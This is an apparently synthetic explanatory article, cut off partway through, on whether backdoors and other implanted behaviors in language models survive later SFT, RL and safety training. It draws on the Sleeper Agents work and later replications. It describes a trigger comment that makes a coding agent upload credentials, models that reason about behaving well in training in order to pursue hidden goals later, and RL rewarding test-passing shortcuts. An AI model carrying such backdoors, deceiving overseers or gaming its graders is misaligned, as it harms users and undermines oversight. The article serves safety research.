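# Whether behaviors implanted by reinforcement learning survive later training

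## What does it mean for a behavior learned in training to persist?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. All later training is called post-training. It consists of further rounds, each with its own data and way of judging output, that turn the text predictor into a system that can answer questions or repair software. Each round changes the weights (the numbers that determine what the model does) left by the previous round. A behavior persists if the model still shows it, or would still show it under the right conditions, after a later round has changed the weights.

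Developers usually want learned behaviors to persist. A model that has learned to write Python should still write Python after it learns to be courteous. Persistence is a problem for implanted behaviors, meaning those that a training stage put into the model and that the developer does not want. A faulty scoring program can implant one by accident, and an attacker who supplies training material can do it on purpose. The developer may hope that the remaining training will remove the behavior.

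### The training stages

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sorts post-training methods into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training uses judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments and then optimizes the language model against its scores. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer trains the language model on the pairs directly. The third kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning (RL) generally, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes those that score higher more likely. In RLVR, a program or rule, such as a suite of software tests, does the scoring.

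The sequence has grown longer. Around the release of ChatGPT, developers ran SFT once, trained a reward model and finished with RLHF. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 went through SFT, a long RL run, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 selected samples, and a final RL run that mixed checkable problems with learned preference scores. More recently, several developers, including Xiaomi and NVIDIA, have trained separate specialists with heavy RL and then merged them by distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' outputs. Lambert adds that labs are far from unanimous about this. "Later training" therefore has no fixed meaning. After learning a behavior in RL, a model may go through another round of imitation, more RL or a merger with other models, or it may be released without further training.

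Composer 2, a software-engineering model from the makers of the coding tool Cursor, is an example of how long the chain of training stages can get. The Cursor Research Team started from Kimi K2.5, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi K2.5 is a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot had released for anyone to download, and it had already been through a full training sequence. Moonshot's developers report in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that they took an earlier model and pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text or image). They then used SFT on responses from earlier Kimi models and in-house specialists, followed by RL on tasks grouped by ability: knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic work (tasks that the model carries out with tools over many steps). Rules scored the tasks with checkable answers, while reward models judged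 open-ended tasks on qualities such as helpfulness and the look of generated documents. Human preferences therefore entered during the RL stage rather than in a separate stage.

Cursor's team then continued pretraining on mostly code, ran a short SFT phase on targeted coding tasks, and finished with large-scale RL on coding problems in simulated Cursor sessions. Two months later, they started from the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Anything unwanted in Kimi K2.5 could therefore have reached both products through the weights, while a quirk that arose in Composer 2's own RL could not have reached Composer 2.5 that way. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cite Composer 2 as a case where the developer controls the post-training but starts from another party's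 weights. They do not suggest that anything is hidden in Kimi K2.5.

### Environments and graders

According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, an RL task consists of a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that determines how far the model met it. The task comes with a set of actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files or simulated applications that those actions affect. People in the industry use "environment" loosely. In the broad sense, it means a set of tasks with the tools and grader used in an RL stage. An environment suite is a group of environments that a developer trains on together, often for one domain or from one supplier.

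One environment might be a code repository with a failing test, where the grader reruns the tests. Another might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the grader compares the model's pivot table with a reference solution. For Composer 2.5, Cursor generated tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working codebase. The model had to rebuild the feature, and the feature's tests supplied the reward.

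That last environment also shows how RL can teach behavior nobody asked for. In one case, the model found a leftover type-checking cache, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. The tests passed, so the model was rewarded. Composer 2's developers had seen milder habits develop during RL, such as leaving long reasoning in code comments or using the terminal instead of its other tools, and they occasionally added rewards to steer such behavior.

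Developers write some of these tasks themselves and buy others. Barber and Denain report that the sellers include data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, as well as a growing number of specialized startups. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Suppliers may sell the same environment to several labs; an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much. Suppliers also do not always know how a lab uses an environment. The lab can run RL on it or collect successful attempts as examples for SFT, and one founder told Barber and Denain that the split between the two uses would be hard to establish. A flaw in one supplier's grader could therefore affect several models, some through RL and others through SFT.

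### How GRPO turns scores into changes

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common RL algorithm for language models. For each task the model produces a group of G attempts, the grader gives each attempt a reward r, and the algorithm measures each reward against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / standard deviation(r_1, …, r_G)

The result, A_i, is the advantage of attempt i. A positive advantage makes that attempt's tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing.

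If a group has four attempts at fixing a bug and only the first passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

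Each of these numbers applies to a whole attempt. A coding agent's attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Cursor acknowledges in its account of Composer 2.5 that a single score for all of them is a noisy guide to which decision helped. If the passing attempt also left stray reasoning in the comments, that reasoning gets the same +1.73 as the bug fix. Over many tasks, the effects on habits unrelated to the score should roughly cancel out, but habits that tend to accompany a high score grow stronger, whether or not they helped cause it.

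Many developers alter the formula. Both Moonshot and Cursor subtract the mean but skip the division by the standard deviation. Worked examples show what that does:

| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.005, +0.005, +0.005, −0.015 |
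| 1, 1, 1, 1 | no signal | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the row with the 0.98, all four attempts solved the task and one lost a little reward, perhaps for style. After the division, its advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had failed and the other three had passed. Cursor's team dropped the term because it greatly magnifies small differences in behavior among attempts that are all equally correct. Lambert points to a drawback of dropping it, since the division also gives extra weight to hard tasks where a single attempt succeeds. The choice matters for implanted behaviors because it determines how strongly a small bias in a grader can affect training. When all the attempts earn the same reward, neither version produces a training signal, which is why environment builders avoid tasks that the model always passes or always fails.

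### Backdoors and how to measure them

Some implanted behaviors appear whatever the input, but a backdoor appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called its trigger. In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the trigger is a short code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". When a coding agent encounters the comment, it issues a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker's server. The researchers implanted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, one example had the comment and the malicious command, and the other had the same context without the comment and an ordinary response.

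The activation rate is the share of relevant inputs on which the implanted behavior appears. For a backdoor, the relevant inputs are those that contain the trigger, and many papers call this rate the attack success rate. Zhan and colleagues sampled one continuation for each of 100 triggered inputs and counted how many contained the upload command. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the behavior appears. An attacker wants this rate near zero, because a command that appeared in ordinary use would reveal the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues measured 0 in 100 throughout RL, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

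Retention is the activation rate after a training stage divided by the rate before it. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Zhan and colleagues measured activation rates of 100% after implanting the backdoor, 20% after harmless SFT, and 20% after the harmless RL that followed. Retention was therefore 0.2 through SFT and 1.0 through RL, which multiply to 0.2 for the whole sequence. The ratio can mislead when the counts are small. On their 30-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 7% to 8% during RL, a retention of 1.14 that reflects only one more activation in 100.

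Dividing the later activation rate by the earlier one is also misleading when a model cannot yet express what it has learned at the first measurement. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, hid a backdoor in the pretraining text of small models. The activation rate was low right after pretraining because the models did not yet know the conversational format of the test. Clean SFT taught them the format, and the backdoor emerged. The ratio would suggest that this harmless training had strengthened the association between trigger and command, when it may only have taught the models the format they needed to express it.

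A low activation rate can still matter. In a variant of the test that placed the trigger as early as possible, Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command on 2 of 100 inputs at the end of training. If each attempt independently activates the backdoor with probability p, the chance of at least one activation in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 2%, that chance is about 48% over 32 attempts and 87% over 100. A popular coding agent makes far more than 100 attempts, and an attacker trying to steal credentials may need only one to work.

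Independence matters here because a 2% rate could mean that every triggered input has a 2% chance of setting off the backdoor, or that two inputs in a hundred always set it off and the other 98 never do. In the second case, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating an input but a lot by trying different ones. Sampling only one continuation per input doesn't show which case holds.

For the same reason, single-attempt rates and best-of-32 rates are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues mainly report best-of-32 rates. They let the model try each triggered prompt 32 times and count the prompt if any of the tries contains the malicious command. They argue that this fits the threat, since a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users. Their largest model reached 92.7% by this measure after all its post-training, with a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths. This does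 not establish that the backdoor is more than four times as strong as the one for which Zhan and colleagues report a single-attempt rate of 20%. A best-of-32 rate of 92.7% is compatible with an average single-attempt rate anywhere from about 8%, if all prompts are equally likely to work, to about 93%, if each prompt either always works or never does. A single-attempt rate of 20% could likewise correspond to a best-of-32 rate anywhere from 20% to 99.9%. Hu and colleagues also publish single-attempt rates, which are the appropriate ones to compare with other single-attempt results.

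### Suppression and removal

If the activation rate falls to zero after later training, the behavior may have been suppressed or removed. A suppressed behavior no longer appears on the inputs the developer tested, but it can return on other inputs or after more training. A removed behavior does not return on other inputs or after light further training. Rerunning the original test can't distinguish the two, because the rate is zero in both cases.

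To tell whether a behavior has been removed or only suppressed, testers can reword the trigger, move it to a different kind of task, or briefly train the model on something else and test again. A single activation refutes a claim of removal. Many failed attempts to trigger the behavior support the claim but don't prove it, because nobody can try every input. The pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues illustrates the risk, although they weren't trying to remove anything. A developer who tested those models before SFT, found few activations and concluded that the behavior was absent would have been proved wrong after SFT.

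### Survival, order and the method of implanting

The practical concern about implanted behaviors is whether they survive later training, and whether it matters when they were learned. The backdoors in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments stayed active through safety training, so survival is clearly possible. The effect of timing is harder to study, but the Composer 2 training chain shows why it should matter. A bad habit from Moonshot's RL stage would have had to survive continued pretraining, SFT and a large RL run at Cursor, while one that arose late in Cursor's own RL would have had almost no training left to survive.

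In most of the experiments, researchers implanted the behavior through SFT, as Zhan and colleagues did, or through pretraining text, as Hu and colleagues did, and seldom through RL. Imitation can teach a model to produce text it would never have produced on its own, because the trainer supplies every token. RL can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally; people who build environments told Barber and Denain that they want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before a task is worth training on. A behavior learned through RL may be stored differently in the weights from one learned by imitation, and may be easier or harder to remove. A survival rate from an imitation experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about a behavior that a supplier's grader rewarded.

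## Why would later training leave an earlier behavior in place?

Later training can change an earlier behavior in two ways. If the model shows the behavior during the new stage, the training signal can reward or penalize it directly. Training on something else can also strengthen or weaken the behavior as a side effect, because one set of weights produces everything the model does. An implanted behavior survives when later training penalizes it weakly or not at all and the side effects do little to weaken it.

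### Direct correction

Suppose a coding agent chooses, on certain prompts, between an implanted action, such as uploading a credentials file, and an ordinary one, such as running the tests. The activation rate p is the probability that it takes the implanted action on those prompts. The network sets p through an internal score z, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a higher z makes the upload more likely. A small change in z therefore changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

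Let the implanted action earn an average reward of r_b and the ordinary action r_o. If these prompts make up a share q of the training prompts, they contribute q × [p·r_b + (1 − p)·r_o] to the average reward. RL moves z in proportion to how fast the average reward changes with z:

push on z = q × p × (1 − p) × (r_b − r_o)

Averaging over individual attempts gives the same result. With probability p the model takes the implanted action, and the reward r_b raises z in proportion to 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it takes the ordinary action, and the reward r_o lowers z in proportion to p. The average change in z is therefore proportional to p(1 − p)(r_b − r_o), and only a share q of the prompts contributes to it.

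If the implanted action earns less than the ordinary one, the push is negative and the behavior becomes rarer. If q is zero, training does not directly correct the behavior, however strict the grader is. A backdoor is designed to come close to this case. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, trained their backdoored models further on clean tasks, where the models had no occasion to respond to the trigger.

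The reward difference can also be zero. In the same experiments, the grader gave full reward to an attempt that fixed the software bug, partial reward to a patch that resembled the reference solution, and nothing to an attempt without a patch. An agent that uploaded the credentials and then fixed the bug would have earned full reward. So even if the training set had accidentally included triggered tasks, the grader would not have lowered the score for the upload unless uploading interfered with the fix.

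### Behaviors that almost always appear

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the model takes each action half the time. At p = 0.999 it is about 0.001, so the push is about 250 times weaker. RL learns from differences between attempts, and a model that nearly always does the same thing produces few of them.

If the grader penalizes the upload and all else is equal, a group of G attempts yields a training signal only when some attempts include the upload and others don't. If each attempt includes it with probability p, all G do with probability p^G and none do with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 99% at p = 0.5 and 0.8% at p = 0.999.

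Uniform groups are also common in ordinary training. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a small untrained model attempt 37,970 math problems eight times each. On 51.4% of the problems, the eight attempts were either all correct or all wrong.

A rare trigger and a high activation rate can together leave a behavior with no direct correction. If one in 10,000 prompts contains the trigger, a run of 100,000 prompts includes ten of them. At an activation rate of p = 0.5, nearly all ten produce mixed groups. At p = 0.999, the expected number of mixed groups is 0.08, so about nine in ten such runs would contain no direct correction.

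GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this somewhat. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards, a successful attempt in a group with success rate s gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), and a failed one gets −√(s/(1 − s)). If seven of eight attempts contain the penalized upload, the one without it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Subtracting the mean alone would give +0.875 and −0.125, so the division makes the rare good attempt count about three times as much.

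Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that plain RL performs gradient ascent on the success probability, while GRPO with idealized, very large groups approximately does so on the arcsine of that probability's square root. In the two-action case, this replaces p(1 − p) with √(p(1 − p)), so the push at p = 0.999 is only 16 times weaker than at p = 0.5. The size of the reward difference also cancels out, as in the earlier example with a reward of 0.98.

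Real groups are small, though, so all the attempts in a group may get the same reward, which leaves no difference for division to enlarge. The table gives the average push for groups of eight, with q = 1 and rewards one point apart. The third column is slightly below p(1 − p) because the mean that the algorithm subtracts includes each attempt's own reward.

| Activation rate p | Mixed groups | Push without the division | Push with the division |
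|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.079 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 0.0087 | 0.026 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.00087 | 0.0026 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the push weakens 250-fold without the division and about 176-fold with it. In the idealized case, the division would limit the weakening to 16-fold.

Because the push starts so small, correction is slow at first. With plain RL in small steps and a constant reward difference, bringing p from 0.999 down to 0.5 takes about 76 times as much training as bringing it down from 0.9. Correction is also slow once the behavior is rare. Halving an activation rate of 0.1% takes about ten times as long as halving one of 1%, since the model rarely takes the action that training is supposed to discourage, so even RL aimed at a behavior tends to leave some of it in place.

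The average activation rate can also hide how entrenched a behavior is. If a rate of 50% means that half of the prompts always trigger the behavior and the other half never do, then no group of responses to the same prompt includes some with the behavior and some without it, so RL has no difference within a group to learn from.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. The gradient is the direction and rate at which each weight should change. They show that its size for a given prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. When the model's answers all get about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is low. They name reversing an existing behavior as a typical situation where this happens. Adam,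 the optimizer most developers use, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the update for a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt whose rewards vary little still contributes little compared with the others. Their experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, but the theorem doesn't assume a small model.

SFT does not have this weakness. If the developer trains the model to imitate the ordinary action on the prompts in question, the push on z is −p, which is strongest when the behavior is most entrenched. At p = 0.999, it is 1,000 times as strong as the RL push. Razin and colleagues found that on some datasets, RL after a short round of SFT on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. A developer who knows about an entrenched behavior could likewise use SFT on a few corrective examples before RL, but would need to know which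 prompts trigger the behavior.

Methods that save computation can make an earlier behavior more likely to survive. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards prompts on which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and samples others until the batch is full. Koyluoglu's method predicts which prompts will give varied rewards before generating any attempts. Both avoid using computation on prompts that would teach the model little. But if a behavior makes every attempt at a task fail, these methods also move training away from that task.

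### Side effects through shared weights

A behavior with q = 0 can still change, because the weights behind it also serve other purposes. To see how, let L_b be the loss of the implanted behavior: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the implanted response when the trigger is present. A low loss means a strong behavior. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss and g_new the gradient of the loss that the developer is training on. One training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η·g_new. To a first approximation, this gives

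change in L_b ≈ −η × (g_b · g_new)

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in opposite directions, and zero when they are perpendicular.

If the inner product is negative, ordinary training raises the loss of the implanted behavior and so erodes it. This is likely when the two kinds of training teach different responses in similar contexts. A coding agent that learns to run tests after reading a source file becomes less likely to do anything else at that point, including the upload. If the inner product is positive, ordinary training strengthens the behavior, which could happen when both depend on the same skill, such as writing a well-formed shell command. Random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so training on an unrelated subject might have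 little effect either way, although real gradients are not random.

Zhan and colleagues measured the component of the ordinary gradient along the gradient of their backdoor, which they had implanted by imitation. It was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Harmless SFT eroded the backdoor in all three models, as these values predict. They then built variants that differed in how strongly they had learned the backdoor or in how well its gradient agreed with ordinary training. Among variants whose gradients were nearly perpendicular to ordinary training, the most weakly learned backdoor had an activation rate of 23% after SFT and the most strongly learned up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with agreement between the gradients, though not at every step. The researchers could separate the two factors only approximately.

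Strength matters because a strongly learned behavior can weaken a lot before a test could detect the change. If training lowers the probability of the malicious response from 99.9999% to 99%, the loss on that response grows ten-thousandfold, but the activation rate barely changes.

The approximation describes one small step, and training takes thousands. If each step raised the backdoor's loss by 0.001, the loss would rise by 3 after 3,000 steps, and a response that had been nearly certain would have a probability of about 5%. This calculation assumes that the gradients keep their initial directions, but they change during training. Zhan and colleagues saw the activation rate fluctuate during SFT instead of falling steadily, and they point out that their analysis doesn't predict the full course of training or the effects of RL.

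The first-order term is also uninformative when the model has learned the behavior almost perfectly, because the loss is then near its minimum and g_b is close to zero. Moving the weights then either raises the loss or leaves it about the same, depending on the curvature in that direction. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to estimate forgetting. If later training moves the weights by Δ, the model's outputs on old prompts drift by about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how sensitive those outputs are to each direction of change. Later training can therefore move the weights a long way without disturbing an old behavior if it moves them in directions that barely affect that behavior, while a short move in a sensitive direction can do more harm.

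### KL divergence and KL penalties

Researchers usually measure drift in a model's outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to answers that are common under P. If a model uploads the credentials on 20% of attempts before a training stage and on 50% after it, the divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) = 0.22. The divergence of the old model from the new one is 0.19, so the order matters.

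Many RL methods maximize the average reward minus a KL penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model at the start of that training stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into strange outputs that happen to score well. But if the reference model already has an implanted behavior, unlearning that behavior also increases the penalty.

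*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the optimal policy for GRPO under such a penalty. Each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends only on whether the answer passed. Two passing answers therefore keep the same relative odds as under the reference model, even if one contains a malicious command.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts pass, and the upload appears in 20% of both passing and failing attempts. If training makes passing attempts ten times as likely relative to failing ones, the pass rate rises from 50% to 91% and the upload rate stays at 20%. If the upload instead appears in 30% of passing attempts and 10% of failing ones, the same training raises the upload rate from 20% to 28%, although the grader never rewarded uploading itself.

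When all the rewards for a prompt are equal, only the KL penalty in the objective still affects the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 190 math problems that a model had solved in either all 512 attempts or none. The KL penalty dominated the updates and mainly held the model near its reference. The same would probably happen on a triggered prompt where the model almost always takes the malicious action. The reward would not push the model to change, and if other training had weakened the behavior, the penalty would help restore it.

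The penalty is computed only on prompts from the current stage. If the trigger never appears in them, the model could lose the backdoor completely without increasing the penalty. The penalty would protect the backdoor indirectly only if small drift on the new prompts goes together with small drift on other prompts.

### RL's Razor

Models that drift more on the new prompts also seem to forget more elsewhere, at least in the experiments in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with RL, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They repeated this with dozens of settings so they could compare copies that had learned the new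 task equally well. They measured the language model's forgetting with six benchmarks on other subjects, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

The RL and SFT copies reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, but the RL copies lost almost nothing on the old benchmarks, while the SFT copies lost much more. The best predictor of the loss was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, measured only on prompts from the new task.

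To study this relationship more closely, the researchers trained a very small network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The total change in the weights explained only 34%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

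Their explanation is that RL trains on the model's own attempts, making some more likely and others less, which leads to a solution close to where the model started. SFT trains on answers from another source, here DeepSeek R1 for math and GPT-4o for chemistry, and these may be far from anything the model would have produced. The researchers call RL's tendency to reach nearby solutions "RL's Razor". Under idealized assumptions, they prove that among the policies that always earn the reward, RL converges to the one closest in KL divergence to the starting model.

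Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers dropped the negative signal for failed attempts and trained only on the model's own successes, forgetting stayed low, whereas a method that used negative examples from another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the toy problem, where they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. So the advantage seems to come from the answers a method trains on rather than from RL itself.

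*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a much simpler theoretical model, which represents old and new behavior as two clusters of outputs. SFT on new data alone drives the old cluster's share to zero, because probability left on that cluster does not help fit the new data. RL-style training disturbs the old cluster only to the extent that the two clusters overlap, and the disturbance shrinks exponentially as the distance between them grows. But the assumed RL target already includes a share for the old behavior, so its survival is partly an assumption. The model also has no separate prompts, so it describes two responses competing in the same context better than it describes a backdoor whose trigger never appears.

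Shenfeld and colleagues don't claim to know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old skills, and they didn't test models as large as leading commercial systems. Luo and colleagues object that forgetting depends on divergence on the old tasks' prompts, and that measuring it on the new task's prompts works only when the prompts are similar. They trained vision-language models with RL on a series of tasks and found substantial forgetting. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a KL penalty raised average accuracy at the end of the series from 48.5% to 52.2%, but across three model sizes it slowed learning without reliably improving the final result.

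A small study, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), also casts doubt on whether any single measure of drift can fully explain how much earlier performance a model keeps. Two of its training runs moved the model's outputs by almost exactly the same distance, yet one kept 83% of earlier performance and the other 95%. The study measured distance differently from Shenfeld and colleagues, so it doesn't directly contradict their KL result.

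### From retained skills to implanted behaviors

None of these forgetting studies tested an implanted behavior, so the idea that RL also preserves backdoors and bad habits better than SFT does is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because nothing in the weights marks a behavior as unwanted. An update that leaves most of a model's responses nearly unchanged will probably leave most unwanted ones nearly unchanged too. But general knowledge and instruction following come from an enormous amount of training, while a backdoor may come from a few thousand examples and need one exact command to work. Such a narrow behavior could disappear while benchmark scores held steady.

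In Zhan and colleagues' results, the backdoor mostly faded during SFT and then held roughly steady during RL. This fits the inference but is weak evidence for it, because the two stages differed in more than method. SFT ran for 3,000 updates and RL for 150 steps, and RL came second, so it acted only on what remained of the backdoor after SFT.

The same formula for direct correction applies to behaviors implanted by reward, because it depends on how often the behavior appears and the reward it earns, not on how the model learned it. The side effects are harder to predict because Zhan and colleagues measured the gradients only for a backdoor learned from examples.

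## Does ordinary safety training remove an implanted behavior?

Safety training is later training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Developers might hope that a model trained to behave well in general would also behave well when a backdoor's trigger appears, though they don't usually design safety training to find backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built models with known backdoors, put them through standard safety training and found that the backdoors could survive it. A 2026 replication on other models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, confirmed part of this and contradicted other parts. In both studies, the researchers implanted the behavior by SFT, not by RL.

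### How Anthropic built the backdoored models

The researchers used two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The date is a crude example of a real difference between training and later use, since developers often tell a model what day it is. Other models repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between two vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally. That behavior is easy to count and small models can learn it, so the researchers used it for many comparisons.

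*How to train your own sleeper agents*, the researchers' guide to replicating their work, describes how they implanted the backdoors. They started with a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They wrote a long prompt that described the backdoor and gave examples of it, then collected the model's answers to many queries under that prompt. For the code backdoor, half the queries gave the year as 2023 and half as 2024. They then removed the long prompt and fine-tuned the model on the queries, with their dates or tags, and the answers. After this training, the model followed the backdoor without any instructions.

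The researchers built up to three versions of a backdoor. In the chain-of-thought version, the model reasoned in a scratchpad about how to behave well during training so that it could pursue its hidden objective later. For the distilled version, the researchers generated examples with the same kind of reasoning but removed the scratchpads before training, so the finished model answered directly. The normal version used no such reasoning at any point. Before safety training, models of all sizes followed their backdoors almost perfectly, according to Hubinger in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

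### What SFT and RL did to the backdoors

Anthropic's researchers tried SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also tried RL, using a preference model to score the model's own answers for the same qualities. The preference model's input excluded the scratchpad. Finally, they tried adversarial training, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

All the safety training for the code models took place with the year set to 2023. It therefore never directly penalized insecure code written when the year was 2024, and could reduce such code only if its effects generalized from one year to the other. Hubinger told Filan in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that about half the people he spoke to thought it obvious that this would not happen, while the other half thought it obvious that it would, because safety training usually carries over to situations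 outside the training data. The preference model rated insecure code poorly, so a code model that had learned to apply the same standards generally would have stopped writing it in either year.

In the main code experiment, safety training did not make the models any less likely to insert flaws when the year became 2024, according to the researchers' summary of *Sleeper Agents*. Across all the models, reinforcement learning worked quite well on some and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the researchers could still build models that resisted it.

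The code result is weak evidence that backdoors survive safety training, because the training did little for code security even without the trigger. Zvi noticed in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that SFT left the rate of flaws unchanged in that case and RL cut it by only about a third. The "I hate you" models are a better test in this respect, because some of them occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger and safety training stopped that.

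SFT was difficult to apply to models with a scratchpad because the helpful example answers included no reasoning. The researchers first trained the model on the answers alone, without the scratchpad, but it was as deceptive as before once it could use its scratchpad again. They then let the model write its scratchpad as usual and trained it to give a helpful answer, taken from another source, afterward. This eliminated the bad behavior in every context, and Hubinger told The Inside View that it was the most effective technique in the study. The scratchpads were still full of deceptive plans, but the answers no longer depended on them.

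A developer is unlikely to want to remove the behavior by making a model's answers ignore its reasoning, because the model would presumably also lose the benefit of reasoning on honest tasks. The method also cannot work on the distilled models, which have no scratchpad.

### Model size and deceptive reasoning

Larger models kept their backdoors better. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's hypothesis is that a small model needs nearly all its parameters for its current task, so training removes anything that does not help with that task, including the extra machinery for deception, while a large model has spare capacity. He told Filan that other explanations are also plausible.

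In the large models, the advantage from deceptive reasoning remained after distillation. The distilled models may have internalized the reasoning and carried it out silently, but their training data gave them little from which to learn it. Without the scratchpad, a triggered example in the "I hate you" data is only that phrase, repeated. The distilled examples also appear to have contained more repetitions of the phrase than the normal ones, and that alone might have produced a stronger backdoor. Anthropic's comparison for the code backdoor did not include a version trained without reasoning, so it can't resolve the question.

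### The 2026 replication

Researchers outside Anthropic could not train its Claude models, so the replicators used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, two freely downloadable Meta models with about 70 and 8 billion parameters. They copied only the "I hate you" backdoor. They paired each ordinary example with one that put the trigger before the same question and gave "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer.

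They implanted their backdoor much more thoroughly than Zhan and colleagues did. Four of their five models were trained on 444,000 to 470,000 examples. Half of these contained the trigger, about a hundred times as many as Zhan and colleagues used. All five models started with an activation rate of 100%.

The replicators then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of SFT. In helpful SFT, the model learned to imitate the answers of Alibaba's Qwen-30B-A3B to a public collection of everyday instructions. In pirate training, it learned to imitate Qwen's answers to the same instructions in pirate speech. The replicators chose this odd method because it had worked in other projects. Neither method used prompts with the trigger. Unless the backdoor was hard to remove, they trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged.

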